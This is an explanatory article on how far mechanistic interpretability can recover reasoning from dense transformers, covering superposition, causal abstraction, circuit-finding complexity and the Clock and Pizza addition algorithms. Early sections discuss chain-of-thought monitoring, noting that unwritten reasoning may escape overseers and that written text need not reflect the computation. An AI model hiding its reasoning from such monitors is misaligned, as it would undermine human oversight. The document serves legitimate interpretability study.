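# How far mechanistic interpretability can recover reasoning from dense neural networks

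## What it would mean to recover a model's reasoning

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training automatically adjusts the constants in those operations, billions of them in a large model, until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody chooses the constants individually, and the finished network contains no description of what each one does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

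The field in its present form grew out of work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and argued that its parts and the connections between them make sense on close inspection. Much of the later work concerns language models, where researchers often try to recover a piece of reasoning.

A language model can write out its working before it answers, and overseers can check this text, called the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that overseers can search it for signs of intent to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity may be fragile. When a model reaches its answer without writing the steps down, overseers can look for its reasoning only in its internal numbers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*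 (2026) links better pretraining to stronger unwritten reasoning.

### The forward pass of a transformer

The language models in this literature are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. A single run from text to prediction is called a forward pass. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides a convenient prompt to follow through a forward pass: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

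Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in an embedding table that covers the whole vocabulary. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position has its own residual stream, so the Dallas prompt has about ten.

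The streams then go through a stack of layers (GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96), and each layer does its work in two stages. Attention comes first. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information between token positions. For positions i and j, the head computes a score A(i, j), which sets how much position i receives from position j. With x(j) for the residual vector at position j, and V and O for two matrices of learned numbers, the head adds this to the stream at position i:

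output(i) = O × [sum over j of A(i, j) × V × x(j)]

The scores A determine where the information comes from, and the matrices V and O determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula keeps these two things separate. On the Dallas prompt, a head might carry information derived from "Dallas" to the last word, "is", where the model has to predict what follows.

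The other stage is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual vector has entries. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual vector's entries and passes it through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is one number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation.

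After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If "Austin" has the highest probability, the software prints it, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass.

Every part only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the contributions of each head and neuron. This makes it easier to work out which parts mattered. But the stream is also a bottleneck. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the entries of the stream by a hundred to one, and just as many neurons in later layers read from it. The individual entries also have no meaning by themselves, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices that read from and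 write to it would produce a model with exactly the same behaviour.

The numbers in this account are either weights or activations. Weights are constants set by training: the embedding table, the matrices V and O, and each neuron's fixed vector. They are the same for every prompt. Activations are what the network computes for a particular prompt: the residual vectors, the attention scores, and the value of each neuron. A recording of activations is evidence about the runs it was taken from. The weights help determine what the network computes on every possible run, but they are much harder to read because they show no behaviour without an input.

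In a dense network, every weight takes part in processing every input, and the designers have reserved no part for a particular job. A modular architecture divides the work among separate parts, or routes it through them, so one can inspect the parts or what passes between them. For example, a modular question-answering system might have one component that finds the state and passes the word "Texas" to another that looks up capitals, and an engineer could find the step by reading that message. A dense transformer processes the Dallas prompt with the same heads and neurons it uses for a recipe or a page of code, without producing a message that an engineer could read.

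### A question with an unwritten step

The Dallas prompt is a two-hop question, meaning that its answer follows from two chained facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, write such a question as r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃. In this example, r₁ is the relation "is in the state of", r₂ is "has as its capital", e₁ is Dallas and e₃ is Austin. Texas, the entity in the middle, is the bridge entity. The question never mentions Texas and the answer need not either, so if the model works out Texas, it does so in its activations.

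The model may reach Austin without working out the state at all. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so training could have linked the two names directly. Yang and colleagues call this a subject-object shortcut. They also describe a shortcut that ignores the subject. A model that has seen "the country of" followed by "United States" often enough can guess "United States" and be right much of the time. Models can take shortcuts in arithmetic too. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, cites evidence that models often treat operations as if their order made no difference. This gives correct answers on problems with a fixed template, but performance collapses when the premises come in random order.

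Someone who sees only the word "Austin" cannot tell which route the model took, because both give the same answer on this prompt. Suppose an engineer edits the weights so that the model names Houston as the capital of Texas. If the model goes through Texas, its answer about Dallas should change too, but if it has stored Dallas and Austin as a pair, it will keep the old answer. The difference matters to a safety team that wants to remove or correct a piece of knowledge.

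Choosing questions carefully can narrow the possibilities. Yang and colleagues found that 85 percent of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts. To build their own dataset, they searched about 4.8 billion documents, as a stand-in for training data they could not see, and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. They counted only cases where the model got both facts right when asked about each separately and did not write the bridge entity, which links the two facts, before giving its answer. In those cases, the best models of 2024 correctly answered about 80 percent of the questions whose bridge was a country, but about 5 percent of those whose bridge was a year, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born.

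The 80 percent score is good evidence that models can combine facts without writing anything down, but the gap between countries and years is a reason not to treat this as one general ability. The score measures only outputs, so it doesn't show where in the network the combining happens or how the network represents the country. A model can also use both routes on the same prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answered the Dallas prompt. Learning more requires looking inside the network with some idea of what to look for.

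### Features, superposition and circuits

Single neurons are the natural place to start, and studying them worked surprisingly well in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads from any side. They called such a property a feature, and more exactly used the word for the direction in activation space that represents the property. A direction is a combination of neuron values in fixed proportions, and the simplest case is a single neuron.

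Other neurons in the same network fitted no single description. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers could find no property common to all three. The network also contained a clean car detector, built from windows above and wheels below, but the next layer spread its signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Such mixed neurons make connections very hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

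The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) analyses the smallest example, in which two features share one hidden neuron whose value is feature 1 minus feature 2. To recover the features, the network outputs a positive value as feature 1 and the magnitude of a negative value as feature 2, with the other feature set to zero.

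| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Neuron's value | Feature 1 read back | Feature 2 read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One neuron can represent two features as long as they aren't both present. When both are, they cancel, and the result is the same as when neither is. Whether sharing a neuron is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If they occur independently and each is present in one input out of a hundred, both are present in only one out of ten thousand, but if each is present half the time, both are present in a quarter of inputs. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data, the networks learned to share a neuron between two features only when features were rare, and otherwise represented just the more important one.

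A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. "Toy Models of Superposition" says it is very unclear how much of its result would carry over from toy networks to real ones, and whether superposition is the right account of large language models is still disputed. If that account is right, there may be no "Texas neuron" to find, because "Texas" would be a direction spread across many neurons, each of which also helps represent other things.

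A circuit is a set of features together with the connections that make them produce some behaviour. A circuit for the Dallas prompt might contain features for Dallas, for Texas, for the request for a capital and for the output "Austin", along with the weights through which the earlier features strengthen the later ones. The simplest way to check a proposed circuit is ablation, which means removing a part, or setting its activation to zero, and seeing what changes. If the model stops answering "Austin" once the supposed Texas feature is gone, something in that feature was needed. But ablation is a crude test, because zeroing a neuron that several features share damages all of them, and the model may then stop answering "Austin" for reasons unrelated to Texas. The model may also keep answering "Austin" after the ablation because a shortcut produces the answer by another path.

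### Four degrees of recovery

Claims to have recovered a model's reasoning vary greatly in strength. The weakest kind identifies the layers and token positions where a step takes place. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) does this for a question that leads from the song "Imagine" through John Lennon to Yoko Ono. The early layers resolve the first hop at the position of the song title, the middle layers carry information to the last position, and the later layers resolve the second hop there. For the Dallas prompt, the corresponding result would be a range of layers in which the model determines the state. Even a precise location leaves open what the model computes there.

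Reading a step means identifying what the activations at that spot represent, such as Texas specifically rather than Dallas or somewhere in the American South. But information can be present in a network without affecting the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested recall and use separately, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether the indirect description made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall made it use what it had stored about Wonder more consistently. Averaged over all types of prompt, they found substantial evidence for the recall and only moderate evidence for the use.

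A harder task is to trace how the steps produce the answer on one input. For the Dallas prompt, the account would run from "Dallas" to Texas to "Austin", include any shortcut that also contributes, and show roughly how much each path matters. It has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes and still does so when researchers disturb parts of the network that the account leaves out. It should also yield testable predictions. If Texas is the intermediate step, replacing it with Ohio inside the model should change the answer to "Columbus".

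Even a perfect trace covers only one prompt. The same model may work differently when asked about Oakland, when asked in French, or when given a city that belongs to no state, and tracing more prompts only explains those prompts. The most ambitious aim is therefore to describe, from the weights, the algorithm that the network uses on all inputs. Olah and colleagues came close for one family of neurons. They worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from simpler ones, then used that description to set the weights of replacement detectors by hand. The replacements behaved much like the originals, though the network also had many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand. When Elhage and colleagues first attempted something similar for transformers, they studied only models with at most two layers and no MLP neurons. They left out the MLP neurons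 because they had had much less success understanding them.

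## What theory says can be recovered

Whether researchers can recover a dense network's algorithm from its weights depends partly on mathematics that applies to networks in general. These results don't require examining a particular model, but they hold only under their assumptions. For example, a proof about the hardest possible network may not apply to a trained one.

### Reading one feature among many

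Under the superposition hypothesis, each feature is a direction. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activations with its direction, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A feature present at strength 1 adds 1 to its own reading. Every other active feature adds noise equal to its overlap with that direction.

If we rotate the space so that one of two random directions of length 1 lies along the first axis, their overlap is the other direction's first entry. The squares of that direction's d entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore 1/√d in size, and it can be positive or negative. When k other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel, and the total noise is about √(k/d).

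In a space of 100 dimensions, each overlap is about 0.1, and 20 active features produce noise of √(20/100), or about 0.45. With a signal of 1, this noise makes the reading nearly useless, because a rule that counts a feature as present whenever its reading passes 0.5 would wrongly report about 13 percent of the absent ones. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a mid-sized language model, the noise falls to about 0.07, and the same rule would wrongly report fewer than one absent feature in a trillion. The noise does not depend on how many features the network stores, since only active features contribute to it.

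The number of active features does matter, and nobody knows what it is for a large model. With 1,000 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the noise is back up to 0.49. The directions in a trained network also aren't random. Training can push features that often occur together towards right angles, which reduces the noise. It can also give related features, such as Texas and Oklahoma, similar directions, so that reading one also picks up the other, however wide the network is.

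### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to compute with its features, which is harder than storing them. Suppose it has to detect which pairs of features are present together. One neuron can do this for a single pair, a and b, by computing ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, so this method needs 4,950 neurons.

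Hänni and colleagues, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), designed a layer that can detect every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds only when at least two of them are present. No neuron represents a single pair, so a later layer checks for a pair by averaging the neurons whose selections include both features. Other active features sometimes set off a few of those neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer as long as few features are active at once. With extra layers that clean up the accumulated errors, a network of width d can imitate a logic circuit of width roughly d^1.5.

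Adler and Shavit proved an upper limit on computing with features in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). For a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise logic, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whereas n dimensions can store exponentially many. The number of weights must also grow slightly faster than the number of computed features. Growth rates leave out constants, so neither result gives a feature count for a real model, and a hand-designed layer doesn't show what training would find.

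Still, the two results together indicate how large a full account could be. A network can't compute vastly more features than it has weights, but a model with billions of weights may have an enormous number to name. The overlaps also create small connections between unrelated features. These interference weights, which researchers can measure in a trained model, would clutter any feature-by-feature description of the network.

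### When several explanations fit

Even a network whose parts are all readable may have more than one good explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines its six parts with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
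| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the network's output is always x₂. The part v₁ produces this output alone by copying x₂. The parts v₂ and v₄ also produce it together, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. Neither circuit contains a smaller one that produces the same output, and the two describe different algorithms, one of which never uses x₁. Of the 64 possible selections of parts, 16 match the network on all four inputs. Five of those contain no smaller selection that also matches, and they are v₁ alone and four pairs.

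Ablation doesn't settle which circuit is right. Removing v₂ from the whole network changes the output to x₁ XOR x₂, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. By that test v₂ is necessary, although v₁ can produce the correct output without it. A stricter test keeps the parts outside the circuit but gives them the values they would have on some other input. All 16 circuits pass, because the parts outside each of them always combine to 0. One could prefer the smallest circuit, but this would be a choice about explanations, since every part runs whenever the network does.

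Trained networks have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues, cited in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), found that many algorithms can fit one network. They worked with Boolean functions and networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, and they tested the field's two main strategies. When they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the activations, several algorithms matched the network's internal computation perfectly, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

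A network with two input bits has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of it has few cases to fit. An explanation of a language model has to fit far more, which should rule out many rivals, though a larger network also allows more candidates. Some researchers would not require a unique explanation and would accept any that correctly predicts behaviour and the effects of changes. Such an explanation is enough for an engineer who wants to edit the capital of Texas in a model and have its answer about Dallas change too. But an overseer who wants to know whether the model considered something needs more if one adequate explanation includes that step and another leaves it out.

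### Causal abstraction and the choice of map

To claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers need a definition of "carries out". Many use causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for interpretability from earlier work by Beckers and Halpern. Take an algorithm for the Dallas question with three variables: city, state and capital. A map τ translates each internal state of the network into values for those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing the algorithm:

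τ(network under change i) = algorithm under change ω(i)

Here ω(i) is the change to the algorithm that corresponds to change i in the network. If i replaces the network's representation of Texas with its representation of California, ω(i) sets the algorithm's variable for the US state to California, and the network and the algorithm must both output Sacramento.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement does not show where in the network each variable is. A constructive abstraction adds that information by giving each variable its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups. This requirement is too strict under superposition, so Geiger and colleagues first pass the activations through a reversible function, called the alignment map, and look for the groups among the transformed numbers. For instance, a rotation can turn a direction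 spread over many neurons into a single coordinate.

A program can search for the map. It runs the network on Dallas and on Oakland, copies the coordinates for "state" from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, applies the inverse map and lets the network finish. It then adjusts the map so that more of these swaps produce the algorithm's answer, here Sacramento. Researchers score the map by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of held-out swaps that produce the algorithm's answer.

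Sutter and colleagues proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function, because for any algorithm that solves the task, some such map aligns it perfectly with the network. Their theorem applies when the network solves the task and the possible inputs are countable, as all strings of text are. It also requires that no layer loses information about the input, that for each possible output every layer has a state that leads to it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

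For example, a network might have stored only the pair Dallas and Austin. Its activations still identify the prompt, so a complicated enough map can convert the activations for Dallas into "Texas" in the coordinates for the state. When someone changes those coordinates to California, the inverse map can produce activations that make the network output "Sacramento". The swap succeeds even though the network never represented a state, because all the reasoning is in the map.

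Such maps exist in practice too. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana", and the algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the swaps succeeded every time in networks that still had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. The choice of map can also affect where a step appears to take place. In a smaller network that compared pairs of vectors, linear maps made the intermediate variables seem to fade in the third layer, while non-linear maps found them in every layer.

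The usual response is to allow only linear maps. Its main justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions. The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. Sutter and colleagues, however, see strong evidence in the literature that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

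Another argument for linear maps is that heads and neurons read the residual stream through weighted sums, so a linear map finds what the next layer can pick up directly. But several neurons together could decode something that no single weighted sum reveals. Some papers restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses only linear maps that do not lengthen a vector, and notes that more than one map can still connect the same network and algorithm.

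Testing the map on new cases may be a better safeguard than restricting its form. A variable that the network really uses for the order of names should work for any names, but when Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the map failed. Running the same search on a network with random weights is another useful check, because any success there must come from the map. Without these controls, a high swap score is weak evidence that the network uses the variable.

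### The cost of finding a circuit

After settling the definition and the parts, researchers still have to find the circuit. Trying every selection of parts works when there are six, but a network with 31 neurons has about two billion selections, and one with 72 parts has nearly 5 × 10²¹.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any method could avoid this growth. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network that makes up a transformer's MLP layers, and treated each neuron as a part. For a single input, finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the output is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed circuit quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finding a circuit that reproduces the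 output for all possible inputs is harder still. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or if a circuit close to the smallest would do.

An easier goal is a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, even if others are superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues call it quasi-minimal. Removing neurons one by one in any fixed order must break the output at some point, because the output is right with none removed and wrong with all removed. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point, and with it a quasi-minimal circuit, in about 20 checks for a million neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which remove one component at a time, are good at this easier problem, and that this explains why the circuits they find often contain parts that do nothing.

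The worst-case hardness results show that no fast method works on every network. They don't establish whether training produces the networks on which fast methods fail. Software routinely solves large instances of many NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design, and Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate some of their single-input problems into a form that such software accepts. They also say that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, though they think the evidence so far suggests they don't.

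### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues used software of this kind to prove properties of circuits in trained image networks. Their method runs the full network and a candidate circuit side by side. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every small change to the image. The method removes a part only if the proof succeeds. For comparison, they ran the same removal procedure but checked only sample images, then tested how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance across the whole region.

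| Images | Parts in network | Parts kept with samples | Circuits that held up | Parts kept with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway views | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every circuit found with the proof held up, though these circuits had a few more parts and took minutes to find instead of under a second. Researchers ordinarily test circuits on samples too, so the low figures for the sampled circuits are a warning about that practice. But the guarantee covers only small changes to particular images. When Hadad and colleagues widened the range of allowed changes to the digit images fivefold, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is too close to the whole network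 to explain much.

They also looked for the smallest possible circuits. If removing some set of parts always breaks the network, every faithful circuit must include at least one part from that set. Collecting many such sets gives a minimum size for any faithful circuit, and some of the circuits for digits were exactly that size. So a search that is intractable in the worst case was feasible for some inputs to this 10,479-parameter network. This does not show that it would be feasible in a network a million times larger.

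For transformers, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a readable program on every input in a stated set. If their decisions differ, the solver can return a counterexample. The method is aimed at individual circuits, not whole language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still described proof and verification as methods for small models. It also notes that they certify how a circuit or model behaves without identifying one true circuit, so they do not solve the problem of rival explanations.

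*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that the circuit will stay the same after a limited number of edits to the example data. Its method repeats the search on randomly thinned versions of the data and leaves parts undecided when their status is too uncertain. This addresses a known weakness of circuit-finding methods, which can be unstable when the prompts or settings change, as Zhang and Wang (2026) mention in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. A stable circuit can still be unfaithful, though, because a search can return the same wrong circuit every time.

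### How long a hidden chain can be

Each layer has two stages, so during a forward pass through a model with L layers, information can go through at most 2L stages between the input and the prediction, or 192 in GPT-3. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because the model processes token positions in parallel and each position can read only what earlier stages have produced.

On the Dallas prompt, a model that uses Texas as an intermediate step has to identify Texas before it can look up the capital. If the facts are in the weights and each lookup takes at least one stage, a chain of k separate lookups needs at least k stages. The facts must also be available in the right order. A model may store both the fact that Dallas is in Texas and the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, and still fail because the second fact is available only in layers that come before the first lookup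 is complete.

Some problems, however, can be solved in fewer stages than they have hops. Suppose a prompt lists nine people in random order and says who reports to whom, in a chain of eight links. In one round of attention, the position for each person can fetch their boss's boss, so each link now spans two steps. A second round extends each link to four steps and a third to eight, with the reach doubling again in each further round. The depth limit applies fully only to computations that nobody knows how to divide up this way, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder each time.

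Writing text lifts the limit on sequential stages, because each new token starts another forward pass. Later passes can read activations from earlier positions, but only at the same layer or a higher one. Only the token the model has just produced goes from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next. A computation that needs more sequential stages than one pass provides must therefore go through the written text, although the text need not be an accurate or readable account of it. Within a single pass, researchers have a finite list of places to look for every intermediate step, because the numbers of stages and token positions are known.

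## Small networks whose whole algorithm was worked out

A large language model has far too many such places for anyone to search by hand. Some researchers therefore train a small network on one task they understand completely. They write the training data themselves, can often test every possible input, and know which intermediate steps would make sense. They still have to discover which algorithm the network learned, whereas in test models with a planted circuit, the circuit is already known.

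### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known account of this kind in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to do addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

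The network soon got its training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

The trained network represents numbers as angles. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and passing a full turn subtracts 113. The network uses several circles, each with its own frequency k, the number of times the numbers wrap around the circle. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113.

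The embedding table supplies the cosine and sine of each input's angle. The attention and MLP layers then multiply and combine them, following two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940. The number 80 is at 328.1 degrees, with cosine 0.849 and sine −0.528. The first identity gives 0.786 and the second gives 0.619, which are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, the angle for 17. Because 130 and 17 are the same point on the circle, the network never computes 130 and then subtracts 113.

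The last matrices then give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. At a single frequency the margin can be tiny, so the network adds up the scores from five. With equal weights, the scores for 50 + 80 are:

| Frequency k | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
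| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 alone barely separates 17 from 25, but frequencies 35 and 52 rule out 25 easily.

Nanda and colleagues first checked this account against the weights. The matrix that maps the neurons' activity to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted waves explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' activity along those directions.

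They then removed each of the five frequencies in turn from the output scores, which clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged.

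This comes close to the most ambitious kind of recovery, an algorithm read from the weights that holds for all inputs, but it isn't quite complete. The formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well, and the predicted scores explained 95 percent of the variance in the real ones. The network improved when the researchers removed what the account left out, so the remainder was mostly noise. The account therefore describes a slightly cleaner network than the one they had trained.

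Knowing the algorithm also let researchers watch it form. Most of the circuit took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on new pairs was still low, so its development was not visible from the outputs alone.

The same method appeared in their networks with other depths and other prime numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports periodic features and the same identities outside token-predicting transformers, in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

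### A second algorithm for the same sum

A small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. A standard one used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. They also trained a version with constant attention, whose heads could not vary how much they took from each position. The Clock relies on attention to multiply the two inputs, and this version learned a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

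The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between the two inputs:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The part in square brackets depends only on the sum, and it determines the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies. The network finds that line using absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily. The first factor depends on the difference between the inputs and sets how far the midpoint is from the centre, and it carries over into the scores:

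Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the Pizza score becomes weak when the inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network makes up for this by using several circles. With one circle left in place, the constant-attention network got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 percent.

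Both complete networks answered every sum correctly, so accuracy alone doesn't show which algorithm each one uses. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula. If nobody had thought of the Pizza algorithm, 75 percent might have looked like a decent fit.

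Zhong and colleagues then trained many more networks, varying the width and the strength of attention. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock and those with weak attention the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. But only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. In others the numbers formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the algorithms behind these for later work. The Clock and the Pizza therefore explain only a minority of the networks in these experiments, though many of the networks trained had unusually weak attention.

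In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of numbers. For 50 + 80, frequency 14 gives high scores to 17 and its neighbours in steps of eight, such as 9 and 25, and the other frequencies eliminate the neighbours. The team found this pattern in networks of up to four layers, and both their theory and their experiments indicate that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

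Their description covers more networks but leaves out the step where the Clock and the Pizza differ. Predicting which pairs are hardest for a particular network still requires knowing which of the two it uses. McCracken and colleagues also recount a disagreement about related tasks. One team proposed a single method for a whole family of such problems. Another team then reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions on one of those problems, combining permutations, and found a different method. Outside arithmetic, Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, also found very different internal solutions among thousands of networks that performed equally well on memory and decision tasks.

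### Finding a path through a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem that is closer to a chain of reasoning than modular addition is. Each prompt lists the edges of a random tree with 16 nodes, then names a goal and the root, and the network has to write out the path from the root to the goal. In one example, the root is 10, the goal is 9, and the edges include 10→3, 10→14, 3→1, 1→15 and 15→9. The first step could be to 3 or 14. To choose correctly, the network has to work out which branch contains 9 in one forward pass, before it has written anything.

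The transformer had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

The network searches backwards from the goal. In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position for 9 now also contains 15. The goal goes to the last position in the prompt. Each later layer can look up the parent of the node it has reached and add it at the last position. Layer 2 adds 15, layer 3 adds 1, layer 4 adds 3, and layer 5 reaches the root. The network can now output 3. With six layers, it can climb five edges, because the first layer only prepares the edges.

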